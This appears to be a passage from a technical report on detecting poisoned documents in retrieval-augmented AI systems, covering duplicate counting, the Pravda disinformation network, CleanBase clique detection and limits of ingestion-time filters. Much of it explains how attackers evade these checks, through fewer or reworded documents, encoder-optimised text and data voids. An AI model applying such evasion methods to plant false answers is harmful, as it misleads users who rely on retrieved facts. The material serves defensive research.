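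The fingerprints took 8 bytes per page, a third of the space that an earlier shingle-based system needed. The basic version ignores word order, though. Like MinHash, it compares wording, so finding a claim that attackers have fully reworded requires comparing meaning, usually with embeddings.

### Counting near-copies over time

A near-copy means little by itself. To find a burst, the operator counts how many near-copies arrive from each source and on each topic in a fixed window, such as a day, and compares the count with the usual one. If near-copies arrive independently at an average of λ per window, the chance of seeing c or more is

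$$P(X\ge c)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{c-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

Suppose a travel index usually receives two near-copies a day about airline support numbers. Nine or more would arrive by chance on about one day in 4,200. If the operator sets an alarm at nine for each of 500 topics with the same average, false alarms will occur about every eight days. An attacker adds 14 near-copies of a page with a false support number. The table shows how the evidence depends on the way they arrive.

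| How the 14 copies arrive | What the operator counts | Usual count | Observed count | Chance of a count this high without an attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All in one day | Topic, per day | 2 | 16 | 1 in 2 billion |
| One a day for two weeks | Topic, per day | 2 | 3 | 32% |
| One a day for two weeks | Topic, per two weeks | 28 | 42 | 0.8% |
| One from each of 14 accounts | Account, per day | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

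An attacker who adds the copies slowly can hide them among normal traffic. A longer window recovers part of the signal, but it also takes in more innocent copies. A count with a 0.8% chance of occurring without an attack is also weak evidence when 500 topics are under watch, because about four topics would reach that level every two weeks anyway. Using many accounts keeps the count per account low, but if all the copies arrive on the same day, the count per topic is still 16.

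Small attacks are hard to catch even when the attacker doesn't try to hide them. An attack with five texts per question could add five near-copies in one day. The total would then reach nine only if at least four harmless near-copies arrived the same day, which happens on 14% of days.

The formula also overstates how well the method works, because innocent copies do not arrive independently. A news agency's story appears on dozens of sites within an hour, and a software release can bring hundreds of manual pages at once. An operator should therefore set the limit from counts observed over several months. The count alone is not enough to tell a hostile burst from an innocent one.

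In 2026, a website posing as an American think tank published about a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, says an advertising firm built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. A count of new documents per source would have caught the burst, but a count of near-copies might have missed it, since the reports could all have been worded differently. The site was new, so it had no usual rate to compare against, and an operator would have needed a separate limit for unknown sources.

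### The Pravda network

The best-known case of mass republication is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 150 of them in early 2025. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they produced nothing original and republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* quotes a statement from NewsGuard's researchers that puts the output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports NewsGuard's figures for 2025 as about six million articles from 370 sites.

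Six million articles a year is about 16,000 a day, or 44 per site. A burst counter with a year of history raises no alarm at that rate, because it is the usual one. Within one language, comparing wording across sites should work better because so much of the material is copied. But the network publishes in dozens of languages, and a translation shares almost no shingles with its original.

#### Do the copies change answers?

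In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of responses, according to Meduza (2025), and NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material that chatbots retrieve. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had already argued that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI systems. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Few people read the sites, which supports their view. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one site at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

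NewsGuard repeated the test in January 2026, and chatbots presented the false stories as true in half the cases. This is weak evidence of a worsening trend, because the second test used only five stories.

In a small controlled audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*) reached a different conclusion. Chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sites and agreed with false claims even less often. Nearly all citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions that closely matched a Pravda story and asked about details mainstream news had not covered. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than manipulation of the models.

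Later figures fit that explanation, but they also show how bad the answers can be inside a void. For Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude's stated it as true in 28% and Mistral's in 48%.

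The language of the question also matters, probably because the amount of reliable coverage varies by language. When journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false report that a Danish student had died in an attack in Ukraine, it correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian, according to Pplware. The German broadcaster NDR got more reassuring results, with chatbots naming the network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. However, a chatbot can repeat a claim without naming its source.

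Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index asked about stories that the sites were known to promote, so their 33%, 50% and 70% are failure rates on questions about those stories, not estimates of how often an ordinary user meets Russian propaganda. Data voids are the better-supported mechanism, especially since Germain's hot dog page worked without any copies. But publishing in volume may still help, because each additional article is another chance to be the only source on some small subject.

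None of these audits varied the number of copies while holding the other coverage fixed, so they don't show how much removing near-copies would help. A test by the Global Disinformation Index suggests that blocking known sites is not enough. It compared 34 of Claude's answers with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. With the list, the number of answers for which those sites turned up fell from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim went from 10 to 13, a difference too small to be meaningful.

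### How common innocent copies are

Most duplication is unrelated to attacks. Broder and colleagues clustered 30 million pages collected by the search engine AltaVista in 1996, linking pages with a similarity of at least 0.5. They found that 12.3 million pages, or 41%, shared a cluster with at least one other page. Of these, 5.3 million were in clusters containing only identical pages. The innocent causes they list include FAQs, program documentation, mirror sites, legal documents and successive versions of the same text.

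Henzinger (2006), in *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages*, used a much larger Google crawl. Removing all but one copy of each identical page eliminated about 25% to 30% of the pages. Of the 1.6 billion that remained, 1.7% to 2.2% had a near-duplicate. The AltaVista figure is closer to these results than it looks, because it counts every page in a cluster. Keeping one page per cluster would have removed 8.7 million pages, or 29%. Both crawls are at least twenty years old, so they are weak evidence about a web full of machine-written pages, and a company's own files may have a very different rate.

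Templates cause most of the false matches. Henzinger had a person judge 1,910 pairs that a shingle-based method had reported as near-duplicates, and only 38% were correct. The method was right about 86% of pairs on different sites but only 34% of pairs on the same site, because pages on one site often share standard text and differ only in the main item. SimHash did somewhat better overall, at 50%. Two databases, one of genetic sequences and one of local history, supplied 28% of the pairs that the shingle method reported.

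A higher threshold does not separate these pages from poisoned ones. The genetic database's pages had 200 to 400 words and differed in 10 to 30 consecutive words. With the eight-word shingles that Henzinger used, two 300-word pages that differ in 20 consecutive words have a similarity of 0.83. A poisoned copy of an airline's 300-word help page with only the phone number changed scores higher, at 0.95, because the one difference that matters is a small part of the text.

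These studies do not give separate rates for syndicated news, software licences or manuals. All three can produce large groups of near-copies, since many newspapers print the same agency report and thousands of software projects include the same licence. Broder and colleagues ignored any shingle that occurred in more than 1,000 documents, most of which came from automatically generated headers, footers and similar text. This reduces false matches from templates and licences, but it would also exclude an attacker's text if it appeared in that many documents.

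Sites can copy false text from one another without anyone planning an attack. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, by the search consultant Lily Ray, describes a Google "Perspectives" update of September 2025 that never happened. Perplexity, an AI search engine, reported it as news and cited two marketing agencies' blogs. Ray theorizes that an AI system invented the update and that sites with automated publishing copied it from one another until it seemed well sourced. In January 2026 she published a fake update herself, and Google's AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours. She deleted the page after feeds and automated copying had spread the claim further. A check for near-copies might correctly flag such pages because several sources repeat one unsupported claim, but an operator would find no coordinated attacker behind them.

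### Keeping one copy or quarantining them all

Deduplication keeps one document from each group of copies, so the text stays available. Treating copies as hostile means quarantining the whole group. On the AltaVista collection, deduplication would have removed 29% of the pages and quarantine 41%, including every copy of many useful manuals and FAQs.

Keeping only one copy also gives some protection. If an attacker submits five near-identical pages to fill the top five places, only one remains and genuine documents fill the other four. This doesn't stop payloads that are worded differently, or a single document that is persuasive enough alone.

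An operator who finds near-copies has to decide which one to keep. A rule that keeps the newest would replace the airline's genuine help page with the copy with a false phone number. A rule that keeps the oldest would reject that copy, but also the airline's own correction when its number changes. The operator therefore has to check how the two differ and where each came from. Changes to phone numbers, payment details and doses are worth reviewing even when the rest of the text is identical.

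Removing too many near-copies can also make answers worse. *Corpus Curation at Scale*, a practitioner's guide from tianpan.co, notes that a product specification, a support page and an FAQ may have almost the same content but match different questions. It suggests a Jaccard threshold of about 0.85 for strict deduplication, higher than the 0.5 that Broder and colleagues used to form clusters.

Burst counting has to run before deduplication, because removing the extra copies also removes the evidence that they arrived together. The operator should keep a record of each removed copy, with its source, its arrival time and the document kept in its place. If that document later turns out to be poisoned, the record shows which genuine copy to restore.

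## Groups of documents that say the same thing

Poisoned documents that share few shingles can still have similar embeddings, because each has to resemble the same question to be retrieved.

Suppose two documents each have a cosine similarity of c with the question. Each embedding then has a part that points towards the question and a remainder that points elsewhere. If s is the cosine similarity of the two remainders, the similarity between the documents is

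$$\cos(d_1,d_2)=c^2+(1-c^2)\,s$$

If c is 0.9 and the remainders have nothing in common (s = 0), the documents have a similarity of 0.81. Two documents that make the same false claim probably have a positive s, and an s of 0.5 raises their similarity to 0.905. The formula also applies to genuine documents that answer the question, so a detector that looks for groups of similar documents will find some that are genuine.

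### How CleanBase finds groups

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, turned this idea into a scan of the whole index that needs no queries. Two of the researchers had also worked on *PoisonedRAG*. The scan has three steps:

1. Link each document to the 10 documents whose embeddings are most similar to its own. A link needs only one of the two documents to have the other among its 10.
2. Take a random half of the links, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and delete every link whose similarity is not above μ + 2.5σ.
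3. Flag every group of three or more documents in which each document still has a link to all the others. Mathematicians call such a group a clique.

Take five documents from an airline's index: three false support pages in different words (A, B and C), the genuine contact page, and a page on baggage. Five documents are too few to set a threshold, so suppose the links across the whole index have a mean similarity of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The threshold is then 0.55 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.80. For simplicity, assume that the first step linked all ten pairs, with these invented similarities:

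| | B | C | Contact page | Baggage page |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| B | | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| C | | | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Contact page | | | | 0.58 |

Four links remain: A–B, A–C, B–C and A–contact page. A, B and C are all linked to one another, so CleanBase flags them. The contact page is linked only to A, so CleanBase does not flag it.

Small changes in similarity can reverse these results. If B and the contact page had a similarity of 0.81, they would form a group with A, and CleanBase would flag the genuine page too. If the attacker reworded C until its similarity to A fell to 0.79, no group of three would remain and all five documents would pass. Evasion is harder with more poisoned documents, because five of them form ten pairs and the attacker has to push at least four of those pairs below the threshold to leave no group of three.

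Jin and colleagues designed the scan for a finished collection. To use it at ingestion, an operator would look up each new document's neighbours and check whether it completes a group. The first two poisoned documents would pass and the third would expose all three, so the operator must be able to quarantine documents that are already in the index. Because the check ignores arrival dates, it still works when an attacker adds only one document a week to avoid a burst counter.

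### What the mathematical bounds depend on

The paper also proves upper limits on both error rates. The limit on false positives depends mainly on how often two documents that are not part of the same attack exceed the similarity threshold. This limit also rises with the number of neighbours per document, the number of poisoned documents and the size of the index.

The limit on misses assumes at least three poisoned documents per question. It depends on how often the similarity between two documents written for the same question exceeds the threshold. The proof cubes this probability because a group of three needs three links. The limit also depends on how often other documents displace the poisoned ones from each other's lists of neighbours.

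The upper bound on the false-positive rate gives an operator little assurance. In an index of 2.7 million documents, the bound exceeds 100% unless fewer than about one in 600,000 pairs of unrelated documents passes the threshold. The paper's example only puts that share below one in 100. The proof also treats similarities as independent, but two documents that closely resemble a third usually resemble each other. Tests are therefore better evidence than the bounds.

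### Error rates in tests

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections with nine attacks. The table gives the results for *PoisonedRAG*. In its black-box version, the attacker copies the question into each document. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the encoder and optimises the start of each document against it.

| Collection | Clean documents | False-positive rate | Missed, black-box | Missed, white-box |
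|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| SciFact (science) | 5,183 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| Average | | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

White-box documents are harder to find because the program optimises each one separately, so their opening words differ. CleanBase also missed 16.5% of documents from Phantom, an attack that takes effect when a query contains a chosen trigger word. It missed 2% or less of the documents from each of the other six attacks, five of which fill fixed templates with instructions to the model.

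For factual poison, CleanBase is a large improvement over checking each document for instructions. DataSentinel missed 98.4% of the black-box *PoisonedRAG* documents, and PromptGuard missed 35.6% while flagging over a quarter of the clean ones. Removing the documents CleanBase flagged cut the black-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 88% to 12%. The white-box attack still succeeded for 73% of questions, down from 91%.

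On Natural Questions, CleanBase flagged about 450 poisoned passages and about 48,000 clean ones, or more than 100 false alarms for each correct flag.

The copied question probably makes the black-box results look better than they should, because an identical opening brings five documents closer together whatever follows it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that at least eight used poisoned documents that contained the question. When they deleted the question from the original *PoisonedRAG* passages, the system still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They did not test CleanBase, so its dependence on the copied question is unknown.

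#### The threshold and the encoder

The pruning step keeps most clean documents from being flagged. Without it, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the clean documents in Natural Questions and 99.7% of those in FiQA, because every document has ten nearest neighbours, however distant, and some of those neighbours are nearly always linked to each other. Dropping the first step instead, and comparing randomly sampled documents to set the threshold, raised the false-positive rate on FiQA to about 26%. On Natural Questions, the same change left 2.34 billion links, too many to search.

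Results also depend heavily on the encoder that the defender uses for the comparison:

| Encoder | Missed, Natural Questions | Missed, FiQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contriever-msmarco (the default) | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Contriever | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 92.6% | 25.8% |

These figures are for black-box *PoisonedRAG*. False-positive rates stayed at 3% or below with all three encoders, so an operator who measured only false alarms would not notice that CleanBase missed nearly all the poison with ANCE. The comparison also has to use cosine similarity, because with the plain dot product CleanBase missed 91.4% of the poison on Natural Questions. An operator with a newer encoder would have to plant test documents and measure recall again.

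### Are the wrongly removed documents redundant?

Jin and colleagues argue that removing some clean documents does little harm, because other documents usually contain the same information. With no attack, the system retrieved at least one document containing the answer for 66.0% of ordinary test questions before cleaning and 65.7% after. But few ordinary questions depend on the 2% of documents that CleanBase removed, and the researchers acknowledge that this test might miss the harm.

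An appendix therefore describes a harder test. The researchers sampled clean documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged, and a language model wrote one question from each. On average across the six collections, the system retrieved the source document for 93.8% of these questions before CleanBase ran and 85.0% after. The average answer score barely changed, from 83.4 to 82.8.

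This is weaker support for redundancy than it appears. PromptGuard had flagged so many documents that it supplied most of the sample. The drop in retrieval implies that CleanBase had removed the source for only about one question in eleven, so the average mostly reflects questions it did not affect. A wrong answer on the right subject can also score well, because the answer score measures the cosine similarity between the system's answer and a reference answer. PromptGuard removed the source document for about nine in ten of the questions, yet the score fell only to 73.8.

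A rough correction is to attribute CleanBase's whole loss to the questions whose source it had removed, which gives an average loss of about 6 points for each of those questions. The same calculation for PromptGuard gives about 11 points. Other documents may have made up for part of the loss, as the redundancy argument implies, but probably not all of it.

### When the attacker knows about CleanBase

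An attacker can evade CleanBase by making the poisoned documents less alike or by using fewer of them. Jin and colleagues tested both.

An attacker who knew how CleanBase works but not its settings had a language model reword each document to differ as much as possible from the others. CleanBase then missed 20.3% of the documents on average, and 41.4% on Natural Questions. A second attacker, who knew everything about CleanBase, optimised the documents to stay close to the question and far from one another. CleanBase missed 96.1% of those, including all of them on the three largest collections.

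The researchers reply that evasion costs the attacker success. They compare the original attacks without a defence to the adapted attacks with CleanBase in place, and report falls of 32.7 percentage points for the black-box attack and 11.5 for the white-box one. Their figures, averaged over the six collections, allow a finer comparison:

| Attack | Success without a defence | Documents missed | Success with CleanBase |
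|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black-box, original | 52.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Black-box, reworded | 46.8% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| White-box, original | 48.8% | 34.2% | 29.5% |
| White-box, adapted to CleanBase | 38.7% | 96.1% | 37.3% |

Rewording itself cost the black-box attacker only about 6 of the 32.7 points. The rest of the fall came from CleanBase, which still caught most of the reworded documents. The white-box attacker lost about 10 points by adapting, and CleanBase then removed barely one more. Once CleanBase is in place, both attackers do better on average by adapting than by leaving their documents alone. (The original attacks' results with CleanBase come from a separate run, in which the undefended white-box attack succeeded 58.3% of the time, so small differences mean little.)

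The geometry explains why the white-box attacker must give up some relevance to the question to make the documents less alike. Five documents cannot all point away from one another, because the average value of s among m documents cannot fall below −1/(m − 1), which is −0.25 for five. If each has a similarity of 0.9 with the question, their average similarity to one another is at least 0.76. If each has a similarity of 0.8, that average can fall to 0.55. Less relevant documents can still be retrieved when few genuine documents compete for the question. The calculation assumes that the detector and the search system use the same encoder, as they did in the test.

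A simpler way to evade the check is to use fewer documents. One or two poisoned documents cannot form a group of three, so CleanBase misses them unless genuine pages happen to complete the group. On FiQA, the black-box attack succeeded for 42% of questions with five documents and 29% with two. CleanBase lowered the rate for five unmodified documents to 13% but did not lower the rate for two. An attacker who expects this check would therefore do better with two documents, or a single-document attack such as CorruptRAG, than with five. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise found that defences based on similarity among poisoned documents can fail when there is only one.

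### Poison written to vary

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) casts more doubt on the claim that variety weakens an attack. Lee and Kim generated groups of six passages that support one false answer in different words, then compared them with groups of near-identical copies on a sample of 500 questions. A filter for shared words caught every group of copies and none of the varied groups.

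Comparing embeddings recovered most of the varied groups, at a price that depended on the threshold:

| Minimum cosine similarity | Varied groups caught | Clean same-topic pairs flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last column counts pairs of passages, so the rate for documents would be higher. If a clean document has ten neighbours on its topic and each pair independently has a 1.8% chance of a false match, the document has a 17% chance of at least one. CleanBase requires three mutual links, which removes many of these false matches, but false matches also tend to come in groups.

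Lee and Kim then gave a language model six poisoned passages, two that supported the correct answer and two others. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were copies and 22.8% when their wording varied. With copies, it more often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Varied passages look like independent sources, so in this test varying the wording made the poison more persuasive as well as defeating a word filter. But *PoisonedRAG*'s texts already differ in wording, so an attacker who starts from them would gain less than this comparison with copies suggests.

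*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares *PoisonedRAG* with an attack that uses varied passages. These passages differ in style and in the reasons they give for the false answer, and one of them questions the evidence for the correct answer. On HotpotQA, against two filters that look for clusters among retrieved documents, *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 2% to 3% of the time and the varied attack 26% to 38%. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded for about 90% of questions.

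Much of the difference comes from limits on shared wording. When Chen and colleagues dropped these limits, the attack's average success against the two filters fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, while its success without a defence rose from 93.0% to 94.8%. Two of the researchers also worked on CleanBase, but the team did not test the attack against it. Within each group, the attack's passages have lower average and maximum similarities than *PoisonedRAG*'s, which should make them harder for CleanBase to link.

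How much evasion weakens an attack therefore seems to depend on the method. Optimising text against an encoder, as CleanBase's white-box attacker did, made the poisoned documents less effective, but planning different passages from the start did not.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, spread the false claim across several documents. By default, they use five 120-word passages, each about 80% harmless. For example, one passage states the false answer briefly, while another treats it as background knowledge. They found that the passages' influence grew as the system retrieved more of them together. A reviewer who read only one might see nothing wrong. But every passage has to contain the question's main terms, which probably keeps their embeddings fairly close.

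### The same signal after retrieval

Several detectors look for close groups only among the documents that a query has retrieved.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents instead of five, discards near-copies and clusters the rest. It then removes the most suspicious cluster of at least three documents, judged by size, compactness and relevance to the query. In 896 of 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another than to the genuine ones. An attacker who used feedback from the defence to choose more scattered documents still succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the defence.

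*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) presents CoordGuard, which gives more weight to pairs of passages that are both relevant to the query. On Natural Questions, removing the strongest group cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7% when the system had retrieved at least one poisoned passage. Giving the passages different supporting arguments did not help the attacker evade CoordGuard, apparently because each passage still mentioned the subject of the question. Chen and colleagues, who tested other filters and also varied the style and wording, got different results.

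With no attack, CoordGuard reduced the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where accuracy fell, the removed group contained the only passages that supported the answer. This is evidence against relying on redundancy, although CoordGuard removes far more than CleanBase does, about half of the retrieved passages on average. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points. A setting that removed only unusually high-scoring groups kept accuracy on Natural Questions at 31.5%, but the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time.

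Clustering can also fail because of properties unrelated to the false claim. When Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones, the share that TrustRAG's clustering stage missed rose from 0% to 82.7%. That stage also removed an average of 24.4% of clean retrieved documents across four collections.

### Innocent groups

A close group shows that documents agree, or at least that they discuss the same thing in a similar way. Many honest documents do so:

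- **Reports on one event.** Ten newspapers may describe the same earthquake in their own words, with the same place, time and number of casualties.
- **Product variants.** A manufacturer may publish a separate page for every size of bolt, with only the measurements changed.
- **Standard case summaries.** Courts and hospitals often summarise cases under fixed headings and in set phrases, so cases with different outcomes can have very similar embeddings.

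None of these studies gives a false-positive rate for any of the three. Jiao and colleagues came closest by adding reworded versions of correct passages to the retrieved documents. GuardRAG removed many of them as a suspicious group, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Adding near-identical copies did no harm because GuardRAG had already discarded them as duplicates. Pathak and Sharma chose bulk uploads of real documents on one topic as the hardest harmless case for a detector of coordinated poisoning.

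CleanBase's results vary with the kind of text. It flagged 0.1% of the scientific abstracts in SciFact but 4.0% of HotpotQA and 3.4% of FEVER. The last two consist of the openings of Wikipedia articles, and articles on villages, footballers or sports seasons often begin nearly the same way.

CleanBase calculates its threshold from the documents in the index, so the mix of documents also affects what it flags. If a small catalogue of parts is added to an index that holds a large encyclopedia and has a threshold of 0.80, most of the catalogue may exceed that threshold. If the index contains only the catalogue, with a mean link similarity of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 1.025. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so CleanBase would flag nothing, including any poisoned documents.

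An attacker could also use the grouping rule to get a genuine page removed. Two close imitations of an airline's contact page would form a group of three with the original, and an operator who automatically removed the whole group would lose the real phone number along with the false ones.

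## Telling a coordinated burst from an ordinary bulk upload

A manufacturer that uploads its catalogue and an attacker who uploads ten versions of a false page both add a group of similar documents. To tell them apart, an operator could measure how alike the documents in a new batch are and compare the result with genuine uploads. Pathak and Sharma designed their sentinel-query gate without covering attacks on a single question. In a follow-up, they tested batch comparison against these attacks and concluded that no check at ingestion can stop such attacks. They offer a proof, but it covers fewer kinds of check than the conclusion suggests.

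### Measuring how alike a batch is

The burst statistic that Pathak and Sharma used is a document's average cosine similarity to the C documents most like it in the same batch:

$$b(d)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{d'\in N_C(d)}\cos(d,d')$$

Here N_C(d) stands for those C documents. The table uses C = 3 and invented similarities for an airline's index.

| Document | Similarity to its three closest companions | b(d) |
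|---|---|---:|
| False support page, one of ten close copies | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Genuine baggage page, from an upload of ten | 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 | 0.83 |
| False support page, one of ten varied versions | 0.85, 0.82, 0.79 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the statistic flags the close copy and passes the other two.

The similarity threshold has to be based on innocent documents that resemble a coordinated burst. Random pages from an index have little in common, so a threshold based on them would be low enough to flag most catalogues. Pathak and Sharma used genuine uploads of many documents on one topic, the innocent case hardest to distinguish from an attack, and set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%.

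Ingestion software also needs a rule for which documents count as a batch. It can hold documents back until enough have arrived, which delays honest uploads, or admit them at once and check them later, which lets users retrieve unchecked documents in the meantime. An attacker who adds documents slowly from several accounts may never produce a recognisable batch. If a large index is spread over several machines and each compares only its own arrivals, the software never compares documents that land on different machines.

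### How much of the attack got through

The attack uses ten documents aimed at one question. Each ranks for few other queries, so it passes the sentinel-query gate. Together they took practically all of the top ten places, averaging 9.9 in a live index of 100,000 documents.

The burst statistic caught every attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but a more varied set of documents escaped detection and still filled the top ten. Pathak and Sharma therefore added a second statistic, which counts how many sentinels the documents in a batch have in common. Documents aimed at one question tend to rank for the same neighbouring queries even when their texts differ. With both statistics, the attacker's documents still took an average of 4.5 of the top ten places.

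The attacker kept about 4.5 places at every false-positive rate up to 10%, and lost them only at a setting that flagged every honest upload on a single topic. Using a fifth as many sentinels doubled the attacker's share of the places, from 44% to 88%.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, most of the harm came with the first poisoned passage, so a check has to remove nearly all of them to make much difference. They kept the questions and the genuine evidence fixed and varied only how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. The model gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time with no poisoned passages, 48% with one and 58% with three.

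### Why matching distributions defeat any rule

Suppose that everything the operator can observe at ingestion has the same distribution in attacks as in honest uploads on niche subjects. Then any rule based only on those observations, even a classifier trained on millions of examples, will flag the same share of both. If it flags 1% of the honest uploads, it will also flag 1% of the attacks.

Proposition 1 in the paper extends this to distributions that overlap without being identical. It uses the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If A is the distribution of attack batches and B that of honest ones, every rule satisfies

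$$\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}\le \mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

A rule's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attack and honest batches. Recall is the probability that the rule flags an attack batch, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest one. By definition, the probabilities of the same event under two distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.05 and the false-positive rate is 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%. The attacker can choose the kind of batch that makes the distance smallest.

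The proposition assumes that attack and honest batches contain the same number of documents, and that the rule uses only the embeddings of the new batch and the sentinel queries, apart from any random choice built into it. Under those conditions, the proposition holds for any two distributions, so it can't show that attacks on an index resemble honest uploads; that claim rests on experiments.

### The honest uploads that defeated the classifier

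Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of attack and genuine batches, using many features computed from the embeddings and the sentinels. It separated attacks from genuine uploads with an AUC of 1.00, even when the genuine uploads were on niche topics that few sentinels covered.

The classifier failed only against honest uploads that the researchers had constructed. They took the embeddings of real documents on one topic and moved them to positions that few sentinels reach, where the attack documents also lie. Against these uploads, the AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing. When the classifier was set to flag 1% of a stream of honest uploads that included constructed ones, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the constructed uploads.

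Under Proposition 1, we would expect these two rates if the distributions were nearly identical. But this classifier's failure to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, since a classifier with other features might find one.

The make-up of the honest stream matters more. The classifier's perfect AUC suggests that it flagged almost none of the genuine uploads. If so, the constructed ones must have made up about a quarter of the stream, because 3.8% of 26% is 1%. If such look-alikes were only 0.5% of the honest uploads an operator receives, a rule that flagged every batch in those positions would catch nearly every attack at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. It would also flag every honest look-alike, possibly including the first documents on a new subject, but an operator could review that many by hand.

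Pathak and Sharma argue that people who upload niche material would produce such batches, but they did not measure how often this happens. The 4.2% therefore comes from a deliberately difficult mixture, and nobody yet knows how closely a working index resembles that mixture.

### Other collections, encoders and readable text

The attack itself held up well when the researchers changed the conditions. On a collection of general web text, the attacker took 7.8 of the ten places despite both statistics. The researchers also rebuilt the whole test for five encoders:

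| Encoder | Lone documents that the gate admitted | Places taken by the group, out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniLM-L6 | 61% | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 9% | 9.3 |

With E5-large, the gate rejected 91% of the lone documents aimed at a question, but the group attack did better than with any other encoder. With BGE-large, the attacker took 4.5 places in the main test and 8.8 here, because the researchers had rebuilt the sentinels and thresholds. The exact number therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and the more reliable finding is that the attacker keeps several places.

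Most of these tests used embeddings with no underlying text. For an end-to-end test, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten readable documents per question, each giving an invented code as the correct answer. The model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the code for 88% of the targeted questions, and never did so without the documents. A perplexity filter flagged none of the documents.

But these documents had to pass only the sentinel-query gate. All ten repeated the same question and the same claim, so the burst statistic might well have caught them, but the researchers do not report trying it. They also filled all ten places, so the model had no genuine passage to read. An attacker who also has to get past the batch statistics would probably succeed less than 88% of the time.

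### Which checks the proof leaves out

The paper's abstract extends its conclusion to "every ingestion-time filter", but Proposition 1 covers only the gate, the burst statistic, the count of shared sentinels and any other rule based on the same embeddings. It doesn't cover phrase lists, instruction density or perplexity filters, which use the text itself. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover comparisons with documents already in the index either, including CleanBase's, but the same argument would probably apply to CleanBase because it also relies on embeddings.

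A check that the proof doesn't cover can still fail. Xu and colleagues built a detector that measured how far each new document lay from its ten nearest neighbours in the index and how similar its two halves were. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents made by the method it was developed against, but only 4 of 64 made by another method. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean documents (20%).

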